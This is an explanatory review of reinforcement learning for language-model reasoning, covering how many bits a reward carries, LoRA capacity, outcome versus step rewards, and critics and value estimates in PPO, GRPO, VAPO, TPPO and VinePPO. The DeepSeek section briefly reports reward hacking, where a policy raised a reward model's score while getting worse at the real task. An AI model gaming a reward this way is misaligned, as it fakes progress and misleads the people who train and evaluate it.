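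Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured that limit directly. They trained LoRA adapters on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorising. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At 2 bits each, a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters could store about 6 million bits, around 20 times the maximum the MATH run could deliver.

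The same measurements weaken a check that Ord made on his pretraining figure. He estimated that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ weights of about 30 bits each and trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, or 3 bits of storage per token. But when Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a small model, it memorised only about 4 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only 0.4 bits per token. This narrows the gap with reinforcement learning by a factor of about eight, but the gap is still in the thousands or more.

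The success of rank-1 adapters is weaker evidence for the bit-counting explanation than it seems. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Gernitis, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with three kinds of feedback: one grade per rollout, one score per reasoning step, and one score per token from a stronger model. Denser feedback should require a higher rank if information determines the adapter size a run needs, but it did not. With one grade per rollout, accuracy was 55.0% at rank 1 and 55.3% with full training. With one score per token, it was 42.7% and 42.0%, respectively.

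Gernitis concludes that the capacity explanation is false, but the runs were too short to establish that. Each run scored fewer than 2.5 million tokens (1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens). Tan and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a model of similar size could store about 2.3 million bits, so each token would have had to contribute nearly a full bit to fill the adapter. The project does show that a rank-1 adapter can match full training for reasons unrelated to the sparseness of the reward.

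*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which can train far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter. It takes the dominant directions of each weight matrix, mixes them with fixed random matrices, and trains only the amounts of each mixture. Because layers can share these amounts, the whole adapter can shrink to a single number. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, using four rollouts per problem for three passes through the data. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same parameter counts reached 83% and 84%.

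The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives two starting scores for the same model, 76% in the text and 88.2% in the results table, so training the 13 numbers added either 15 points or about 3. Results on harder problems are more informative. The average over six benchmarks after training on competition mathematics was as follows.

| Numbers trained in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average over six benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
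|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 16.0% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 16.7% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 20.0% |

Thirteen numbers thus recovered about two-thirds of the gain from full training. At 16 bits each, they hold 208 bits, while the 90,000 rollouts of the GSM8K run could have delivered up to 90,000 bits. The untrained model must already have contained nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that it contained the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. All the tests were in mathematics, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

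### What the bits are about

The AI researcher Beren Millidge at first accepted the argument from information but then found it hard to reconcile with results. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of steps. Strong gains sometimes appear within ten steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. In July 2026, he proposed that the difference comes from what the bits are about. An outcome reward's single bit concerns success at the task, while most of the many bits from pretraining concern the wording of text that has little to do with any particular task. Those bits are noise for learning the task, and they can drown out the few that matter. Patel also grants that the bits from reinforcement learning are more valuable.

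Suppose a policy solves a problem 1% of the time. A new policy could always solve it by writing only the old policy's successful solutions, in the same relative proportions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the new policy and the old one is exactly $-\log_2 0.01$, or about 6.6 bits for the whole rollout, whatever its length. A correct solution of 20,000 tokens written by someone else might contain about 20,000 bits, based on Thinking Machines Lab's figure of roughly one bit per token for typical training text. Most of those bits would concern the writer's phrasing and choice of method.

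Morris and colleagues explain their results in the same way. With rewards, the features of a solution that matter to success correlate with the grade, and irrelevant ones average out over many rollouts. A worked example doesn't show which features matter, so supervised fine-tuning has to absorb all of them. Tan and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. On three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as GRPO did at the same accuracy.

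The weights show a similar contrast. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared released versions of open models before and after different stages of training. A long stretch of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third of their overall size, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers moved them by about a thousandth. But the reinforcement learning changes affected the models' outputs roughly 400 to 1,500 times as much as random changes of the same size, while the pretraining changes affected them no more than random ones. These figures measure how much the outputs changed, not how much they improved. Training on people's preferences between answers often had an even larger effect relative to random changes, so this large relative effect is not unique to outcome reward. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also argues that the useful change is sparse, and that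 the base model's uncertainty predicts which tokens it affects.

Millidge's argument from supervised fine-tuning is weaker than his others. He notes that fine-tuning on a model's own successful rollouts provides a target at every token, yet does worse than a policy gradient. But the model wrote those targets, so the only outside information in them is which rollouts passed. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE is exactly this kind of fine-tuning. The comparison therefore shows the value of a baseline and of learning from failures, but doesn't test whether dense outside information would help.

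Millidge's account is also compatible with Karpathy's complaint about noise, because even a reward that is all signal produces a noisy update when the optimiser applies it to every token. Millidge accepts that rewards carry few bits. He thinks reinforcement learning works when the base model is already within a few bits of the desired behaviour, and could never teach a model language from scratch. Developers increasingly use mid-training, a stage after general pretraining with text closer to the intended tasks, to bring the model nearer to that behaviour.

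### What a ceiling on bits rules out

The ceiling applies to information about how the checker grades answers. It does not apply to capability, because a model may already have the information it needs without being able to use it reliably. For example, the answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the question, so the model has to carry out the calculation but needs no outside facts.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the extreme case by assigning rewards at random. They prove that such rewards carry zero bits about correctness. They trained OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from many points in its training, on synthetic arithmetic problems. The version from soon after the start of mid-training initially solved 13.5% of the test problems. After 500 steps with random rewards, it had gained 26.8 percentage points on average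 over eight runs, and four of the runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. They attribute the gain to the prompts eliciting useful behaviour, which chance sometimes reinforces.

Random rewards are not a reliable training method. Across twelve mid-training versions, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. For the last version before mid-training, random rewards added 4.3 points and correct rewards added 79.5, so correctness information clearly helps. But a reward without it can sometimes raise accuracy a great deal, so the number of bits in a reward does not limit how much performance can rise. It does not predict the rise either. Mao and colleagues found two versions of the model that both started at 3.5% accuracy. With the same training on correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

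The ceiling does apply to facts that the model doesn't have and can't work out. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in some training answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the policy rarely or never guessed them. An eight-digit number contains 26.6 bits, so a budget of 320,000 bits would be enough for about 12,000 of them if every rollout delivered a full bit. But a random guess is right once in 100 million attempts, so in nearly every group all the rollouts fail and the grades carry almost no information. These results partly support Ord's worry about breadth. Outcome reward is a poor way to teach the large stock of facts that pretraining supplies, but the results leave open how widely a skill spreads when it draws on facts the model already has.

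The limit of one bit per rollout comes from using a single pass/fail reward in a policy gradient. Thinking Machines Lab says the limit "isn't a fundamental property of RL". A separate pass/fail score for each of 1,000 steps would raise the ceiling to 1,000 bits, although correlated or inaccurate scores would deliver less. In distillation, a stronger model supplies a target at every token. The network in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, learned from the result of each game and also learned to match the move probabilities that a search produced at every position.

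A system can also learn to predict what it observes, an approach called model-based reinforcement learning. This matters most for agents, which may read thousands of lines of error messages, test results and documentation over a million tokens of work on a piece of software. That text contains far more than one bit of information about how the software behaves, but a standard policy-gradient update does not train the model to predict any of it.

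## The case for rewarding only the outcome

One bit per rollout can still be worth a great deal if it is reliable and trainers can collect it millions of times.

### A reward that is hard to fool

An automatic checker grades a rollout in a fraction of a second and applies the same standard to every rollout. A learned reward model is easier to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a case in DeepSeek's own training where the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming.

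Checking only the answer also lets the model use its own method. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human solutions are poor training examples because people often leave out the steps where they check or reconsider their work. They therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. They gave equal weight to an accuracy reward, for a correct answer or working code, and a format reward, neither of which depended on what the reasoning contained.

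The 10,400 training steps ran on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, excluding pretraining. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's reasoning grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although the model was not directly rewarded for reconsidering its work.

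Some of this has other explanations. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on rollout length to 65,536 tokens, and "wait" became common at about the same time. The base model was also trained on web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models, so its training data may have included similar reasoning. To check this, DeepSeek applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. The resulting model reached 22.3% on the same AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Outcome reward can therefore produce a large gain in a model that was not trained on a reasoning model's transcripts.

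Because R1-Zero was free to reason in any way, it mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought, and its working was hard to read. When DeepSeek rewarded a smaller model for keeping to one language, the model's mathematics scores held steady and its coding scores slipped slightly, so imposing at least this one human preference did little harm.

A more serious objection is that good checkers exist only for some tasks. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics data because their correctness was hard to determine. Its science data consisted of 22,000 multiple-choice questions with four to eight options, so a blind guess earns the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. DeepSeek had no rule for checking writing or general helpfulness, so it used reward models, but only in the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's training because longer use led to reward hacking. The case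 for rewarding only the outcome is therefore strongest for problems with short, definite answers that are hard to guess.

### Sampling as credit assignment

Karpathy objected that nobody reviews which parts of a successful attempt helped. Defenders can reply that a large set of rollouts serves the same purpose as such a review. If substituting an answer back into the equation helps, that check appears more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, while a useless remark appears equally often in both.

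This is more than a correlation because the software draws each token at random, much as a medical trial assigns patients to treatments, so luck elsewhere in the rollout averages out, as it did for the harmless detour.

However, the policy almost never writes the same 5,000 tokens twice, so the trainer rarely has two rollouts that match up to a late point and then diverge. It has to compare rollouts with different texts, on different problems. This can work because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that makes checking more likely in one algebra problem also tends to make it more likely in others. A pretrained model already represents these situations as similar, whereas a network with random weights would have to learn about each one almost separately.

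R1-Zero depended heavily on this pooling. Its run went through the questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions with an average of 26 rollouts each. That is far too few rollouts to judge a modest idea on one problem, since the good idea in the earlier example, with an advantage of 0.09, needed about 1,000. But if the idea is a general habit that helps equally on every problem, it appears about 51 times in each of R1-Zero's batches of 512 rollouts, so two training steps provide the 100 appearances it needs. A habit with an advantage of only 0.01 would need about 8,500 appearances, or 165 steps.

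Larger batches help because they collect more evidence before the policy changes. The noise in small batches can also average out over time, but by then the policy has changed, partly in response to that noise.

A strong pretrained model also matters because some rollouts have to succeed. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses became repetitive as they grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large model, but its success with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math suggests that specialised pretraining can make up for a smaller size.

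The weakness of sampling is the number of attempts it needs. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a learner with only outcome labels can test whether a step was correct only by how much the step changes the distribution of outcomes. Halving that difference quadruples the number of samples needed. Suppose 1,000 steps contribute equally to raising the pass rate by 50 percentage points. Each adds 0.05 points, and telling that apart from chance at a pass rate near 50% takes about 4 million appearances of the step, compared with 5.3 million rollouts in R1-Zero's whole run. Pooling can supply that many appearances of a habit that recurs many times in every rollout, but not of a decision specific to one problem. Sampling also doesn't help where attempts are scarce, as with Patel's founder and her one business.

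### What theory says about outcome data

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) concluded in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, given good coverage, learning from only the total reward of each rollout is statistically no harder than learning from the reward at each step, up to polynomial factors in the horizon $H$ (the number of steps).

A haulage company's toll records illustrate the idea. Its trucks drive through a row of towns joined by 20 stretches, each with a choice of two toll roads. There are over a million possible routes but only 40 roads. The company wants the cheapest route, but its records contain only the total toll for each trip. If past drivers chose roads at random, the company can compare the average total for trips that used the left road on stretch seven with the average for trips that used the right one, because the tolls on the other stretches average out. By doing this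 for every stretch, it can find the cheapest route even if no driver has taken it.

Coverage measures how well the recorded trips represent the behaviour the learner wants to evaluate. In the definition that Jia and his co-authors use, it is the largest ratio, over all steps, states $s$ and actions $a$, between how often the new policy $\pi$ takes that action in that state and how often the policy that produced the data did:

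$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

On each stretch, the cheapest route takes one particular road 100% of the time and past drivers took it 50% of the time, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is $1/0.5 = 2$. The same ratio for complete routes is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Researchers commonly thought that learning from totals required coverage of complete routes, for which this ratio can grow exponentially with length. Jia and colleagues proved that coverage of single steps is enough.

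Their procedure assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then passes the data to any algorithm designed for step rewards. With $n$ rollouts, the error in a policy's estimated total reward is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails.

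The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. The estimated tolls might be too high early in the trip and too low later, so that every total matches, and a new policy might then pick only the roads with errors in one direction. The proof rules this out using the towns where routes meet. Given the town a driver is in, the roads ahead don't depend on the roads behind. If the accumulated error varied much with the route to that town, the totals would be noticeably wrong for some trips. Since the totals fit, the error up to each commonly visited town must be about the same for every route there, and an error shared by all routes doesn't affect which is cheapest. Towns where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often.

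A polynomial factor can still be enormous. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that, with step rewards between 0 and 1 and good coverage, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best total takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts in the worst case, and no algorithm can do better. The paper compares this with a known lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for data with step rewards, so outcome data add a factor of $H$. For an agent that makes 30 tool calls, counted as 30 steps, that means 30 times as much data. If each token of a 100,000-token rollout counts as a step, it means 100,000 times as much, and a week of data collection would become 1,900 years. Real problems may be much easier than the worst case, but we can conclude little about long rollouts from a guarantee that allows this large a difference.

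### Where reasoning departs from the theory

Tolls add up, but a mathematical solution is often more like a combination lock, which opens only if every part is right. If a lock has 20 switches that can each be up or down, a learner told whether each switch is right can work out the whole combination from one attempt. A learner told only whether the lock opened has to guess, and a random guess succeeds about once in a million attempts. Ren and Xie proved that with all-or-nothing rewards like this, the number of rollouts needed to learn from recorded outcomes can grow as $2^H$, even when $C_{\text{sa}}$ is no more than 2.

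But a pretrained model doesn't set the switches at random. If it gets each of 100 necessary steps right 99% of the time, it solves the problem in 37% of rollouts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in 38,000. Outcome reward may therefore be practical for one model but not for a slightly weaker one.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the positive result to learners that collect their own rollouts, as reasoning models do in training. Their guarantee depends on how well the best possible single dataset could cover all the policies under consideration. But they also constructed a problem that is hard to learn from outcomes even though it has only two steps. Its reward function has $d$ unknown parameters, and learning it takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$ from outcomes, compared with about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ from step rewards.

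The proof also relies on different sequences of steps passing through the same state. A language model's state is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when they discuss token-level training on preferences, that coverage of single steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole rollouts. The exponential advantage they proved therefore disappears for language models.

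Coverage of whole rollouts can still be good. The ideal policy described earlier writes only the model's own successful solutions. It produces each one exactly $1/p$ times as often as the model does, where $p$ is the model's pass rate, regardless of the solution's length. The coverage coefficient is 5 at a pass rate of 20% and a million at a pass rate of one in a million. The theory therefore also implies that the pretrained model must already succeed sometimes.

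The word "process" has a narrower meaning in these theorems than in most debates about reasoning models. It refers to the parts that add up to the total reward. If the only reward is a check of the final answer, every part except the last is zero, so outcome data and process data are the same. The theorems do not compare outcome reward with feedback from an expert who can recognise a mistake when it happens. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported an experiment closer to that comparison. It trained models to judge mathematical solutions, using the same solutions with either step labels or outcome labels. The models trained on step labels did better by a significant margin at every amount of data. The experiment did not train a policy, however, so it doesn't settle the question either.

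Jia and colleagues suspect that such gaps come from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in outcome data. If so, this is an awkward defence of present practice, because the algorithms in the proofs estimate a reward for every step, whereas GRPO gives all tokens in a rollout the same advantage. The rollouts could contain the necessary information and the training algorithm could still use it badly, which is close to what Karpathy said.

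### Learning the steps from the answer alone

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved a result about policy gradients themselves in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. They studied a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its input describes two separate chains of points and gives a starting point on one of them. The model must name the last point of that chain. It writes one point at a time, and can move forward, move back or jump to the other chain. It stops when it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that is the right end.

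Many strategies earn nearly the full reward, including moving back and forth along the correct chain for a very long time. Yet the researchers proved that, under suitable conditions, training leads the model to go straight to the end. In this small case, outcome reward removes the detours that Karpathy feared it would reinforce, even though it doesn't penalise them directly.

The main condition is that the training data contain enough easy examples, which start near the end of a chain. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of jumping chains at each step. If the end is three steps away, the model gets there without a jump 73% of the time, so the reward reflects how well it handled each step. If the end is 50 steps away, that figure falls to 0.5%. After a jump, either end is equally likely, so the reward is almost random, and a small improvement at one step barely changes the chance of getting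 it. With a fixed share of easy examples, the training time needed grows with the square of the chain length, and the model can then handle longer chains as well. With no easy examples, its behaviour barely changes even after training for a time exponential in the chain length.

The same pattern appeared when Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations, with a reward for the correct answer and format.

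| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy on problems of difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on easier problems alone worked far better than training on the problems in the test, a result broadly consistent with Minsky's advice about graded problems. But models trained only on very simple problems also failed the hard ones. On a version of the task with a single chain of equations, the model traced the equations back from the question and then computed the values in order in 98 of 100 correct solutions, although no reward depended on that procedure.

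The proof assumes a one-layer network that is already more likely to move forward than back. It also uses the exact average gradient, which removes the sampling noise that Karpathy mainly complains about. Experiments with sampled rollouts gave similar results on the same small task, but that task has only three kinds of move, and solving it takes the same one every time.

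## Estimating the value of a half-finished attempt

For a reasoning model, a value function estimates the chance of eventual success from a partly finished rollout. A sharp fall in the estimate points to a likely mistake, much as a chess player who loses her queen knows before checkmate that something went wrong. GRPO has no such estimate, only an average for the whole problem.

### Sutton's and Sutskever's argument

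In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked how an AI could learn from a reward as distant as the sale of a start-up after ten years. Sutton replied that the field already has the answer in temporal-difference learning. A chess program learns a value function that predicts the result of the game. When the program takes an opponent's piece, the prediction rises, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. In the same way, a founder who makes progress becomes more confident of reaching the goal, and that added confidence rewards the steps along the way. In the Communications of the ACM interview, Barto traces the idea to theories of animal learning. Sutton cites TD-Gammon, Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program, as an early success and credits it with beating the world's best players.

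When Patel asked whether learning with a value function could capture everything a new employee picks up on the job, Sutton said he wasn't sure. He thinks an agent should learn most of what it knows about the world by observing what its actions lead to, with reward as a small but crucial part.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar case in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. With the usual method, he said, a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions and learn nothing until it proposes a solution. If the model concludes after a thousand steps that an approach is unpromising, a value function could provide a training signal for the decision to try it, well before the model reaches a final answer.

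Patel objected, attributing the point to *DeepSeek-R1*, that a network may be unable to learn what a half-finished rollout is worth because there are so many possible rollouts, especially when a model often starts with a wrong idea and then corrects it. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he conceded that anything a value function can do is possible without one, "just more slowly", and he considers the poor generalization of current models a more fundamental problem.

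### From estimates to credit

The network that computes the value function is called a critic. The temporal-difference error compares its estimates before and after a step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the estimated chance of success before step $t$, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the estimate after it, and $r_t$ is any reward received at that step. With outcome reward, $r_t$ is zero until the last step, where the final reward replaces the next estimate.

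Suppose a rollout has three steps. The critic estimates a 0.5 chance of success at the start, 0.6 after the first step and 0.2 after the second, and the third step ends in a wrong answer. The errors are +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2. The first step slightly raised the estimated chance of success, and the second lowered it the most. With a group average of 0.5, GRPO would give each of the three steps an advantage of −0.5, whereas the critic divides a total of −0.5 among them.

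Temporal-difference learning also uses these errors to train the critic. The drop from 0.6 to 0.2 suggests that 0.6 was too high, so the optimiser lowers the estimate for that position and similar ones. This is called bootstrapping, because the critic learns from its own later estimates as well as from actual results.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the standard method in PPO, lets a trainer choose how far to trust the critic. It adds later errors to the current one, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 at each step:

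$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

| Step | Estimate before and after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 → 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| Second | 0.6 → 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.59 | −0.60 |
| Third | 0.2 → failure | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At $\lambda = 0$, a step's credit depends only on the estimates on either side of it, so luck later in the rollout adds no noise. But errors in the estimates carry over into the credit. If the true chance after the first step was 0.4, that step made success less likely but still got positive credit. More sampling doesn't remove this bias. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the credit is the final reward minus the estimate before the step. The critic then serves only as a baseline, and a wrong baseline adds noise without bias.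 But the good first step gets −0.5 because of what came after it. Values of $\lambda$ in between reduce this noise but add some bias.

Earlier researchers also divided the credit in other ways. RUDDER (2018) trains a network to predict the final reward from the sequence so far and credits each step with the change it makes to the prediction. Hindsight credit assignment (2019) compares how likely an action was, given the eventual outcome, with how likely the policy was to choose it.

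### What went wrong with learned critics

One reason to drop the critic was the memory it needed. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) put this at 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. A bigger problem was that critics' value estimates for long reasoning were often wrong.

A critic learns from the same sparse grades as the policy. If a rollout fails, the training target is 0 at every position, including those before the mistake. The critic can learn that an early position was promising only by averaging over many similar rollouts, and the correct value changes whenever the policy does. The critic adds no information about correctness beyond the grades, but it can apply what earlier rollouts showed about similar positions.

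In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) traced PPO's failure on long reasoning to two common practices. One was starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model is trained to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic's scores rise along a response whatever its quality, and each step looks like progress. These false gains add up, and the earliest tokens are credited with the most. In the experiments, the policy's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell.

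The other practice was to set $\lambda$ to 0.95 when calculating the critic's training targets. The weight of the final reward then falls by 5% per token, to about 0.6% at a distance of 100 tokens and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000. For tokens early in a long rollout, the critic therefore learned almost entirely from its own estimates for later tokens.

Even a critic that looks well trained can estimate the value of individual steps poorly. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic on competition mathematics by running 256 continuations from each intermediate step and taking the success rate as the true value. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in results, which is the usual measure of fit. But when they gave it five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. A critic can probably fit well by estimating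 how hard each problem is, which doesn't help it compare steps on the same problem. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data more closely.

Two years later, the same weakness appeared in newer models. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 128 continuations from each of nine points in a response to estimate how the chance of success changed between points, then checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction. It did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one response, the model went from a correct equation to the false claim that $x = 0$ was its only solution. The chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, but the critic's estimate rose by about 4.

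### Critics that succeed on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues fixed both faults. They first trained the critic on completed rollouts from a fixed policy until its predictions fitted the results. During reinforcement learning, they then used $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and kept $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy. The score on AIME problems rose from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has almost no direct effect on tokens more than 100 places from the end, so the critic supplied nearly all the training signal over most of each rollout. The result is good evidence that a critic can guide training on long reasoning.

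*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, adjusts $\lambda$ to the response length $l$, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the final reward keeps a weight of about 0.14 at the first token of any long response. Qwen2.5-32B trained with VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, over 10 points more than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. But VAPO also trains the policy on its own correct rollouts with a supervised loss, so the critic may not account for the whole difference.

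A critic can also help when used only as a baseline. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes Open-Reasoner-Zero, which made large gains with ordinary PPO at $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies least on the critic.

Wang and colleagues changed how the critic represents its estimates. By Bayes' rule, a step multiplies the odds of success by its probability in rollouts that go on to succeed divided by its probability in rollouts that go on to fail. In the three-step example, the second step took the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, so the odds fell from 1.5 to 0.25, which means the step is six times as likely in failing rollouts as in successful ones. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so their critic, TPPO, outputs one number per token and adds up the numbers so far to get its estimate. It trains only on final outcomes, like an ordinary critic. The table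 gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with eight rollouts per problem.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

VAPO's lead over methods without a critic did not carry over to these smaller models, whose training responses were limited to 8,192 tokens. TPPO's gains are large, but they probably don't come mainly from better detection of mistakes. With the policy held fixed, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. Its estimates were closer to the true values at every position tested, so much of the gain may come from better baselines.

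Judging a half-finished proof in a single pass may be too hard. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that ordinary critics do not improve reliably with size. It proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value, which makes each estimate slower but more accurate. Policies trained with this critic outperformed those trained with ordinary critics or no critic.

For agents, *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) also trains the critic to predict success, and reports better results than PPO with fewer interaction steps. The critic also explained more of the variance on all five benchmarks, although the *VinePPO* tests show that this measure is a poor indicator of how well a critic ranks steps.

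Other recent work uses the critic to make training more efficient. *S3AC* (2026) points out that GRPO can't use a group until its slowest rollout has finished, whereas a critic provides a baseline for a single rollout. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, freezes it, and continues training with its estimates as the only reward. The paper reports that this matched ordinary training while using fewer resources.

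The most systematic comparison comes from Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, who carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They measure an update by the cosine of its angle to the true policy gradient, which is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a useless one. On average, this is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of rollouts in a batch, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the score that an unlimited batch would reach. A biased critic lowers both $\nu$ and $c$. To take invented figures, suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, and PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$. With 64 rollouts, PPO leads by 0.39 to 0.25. With 4,096, GRPO leads by 0.90 to 0.78.

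The experiments followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, GRPO matched the version of PPO that relied least on its critic at 256 rollouts per batch, and overtook the version that relied most on it at 1,024. On tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 65,536 tokens and 64 turns, PPO still led at 512 rollouts, and GRPO drew level only at 2,048, the largest batch tested. The terminal results rest on one training run per setting, and the critics had an advantage because they were given information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution to each mathematics problem. Wei and colleagues conclude that a critic is worth using when the compute budget is small. With a larger budget, GRPO reaches similar accuracy with less compute. This is close to Sutskever's concession, though longer tasks extend the range in which a critic helps.

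### Counting successes from the middle

A trainer can also estimate the value of a partial solution directly, by having the model finish it many times and measuring the share of continuations that succeed. This is harder with an agent that has already changed files or sent messages, because those actions are harder to undo.

Kazemnejad and colleagues built VinePPO on this idea. It replaces PPO's critic with nine restarts from each reasoning step and keeps the rest of the algorithm. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and seven of nine succeed after it, every token in that step gets an advantage of 4/9, or about 0.44. The standard error of that difference is about 0.21, so nine restarts can reliably detect only large changes in a single rollout. But the estimates are unbiased, and the noise averages out over many rollouts. Unlike a critic, restarts add new information, because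 the checker grades every continuation. The model does not train on the continuations.

The VinePPO experiments used RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on school-level word problems and on MATH. The baselines were PPO and four methods, including GRPO, that give every token in a response the same weight. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder set. It had higher test accuracy than the others at the same training accuracy, so its lead did not come only from fitting the training problems faster.

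Each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the larger model and one-third for the smaller. Increasing the restarts per step from one to three and then to nine improved accuracy each time and reduced the total time needed. The comparison with GRPO is less clear because VinePPO sampled its restarts in addition to the 64 rollouts per question that every method trained on. With the same total sampling, GRPO could have used much larger groups.

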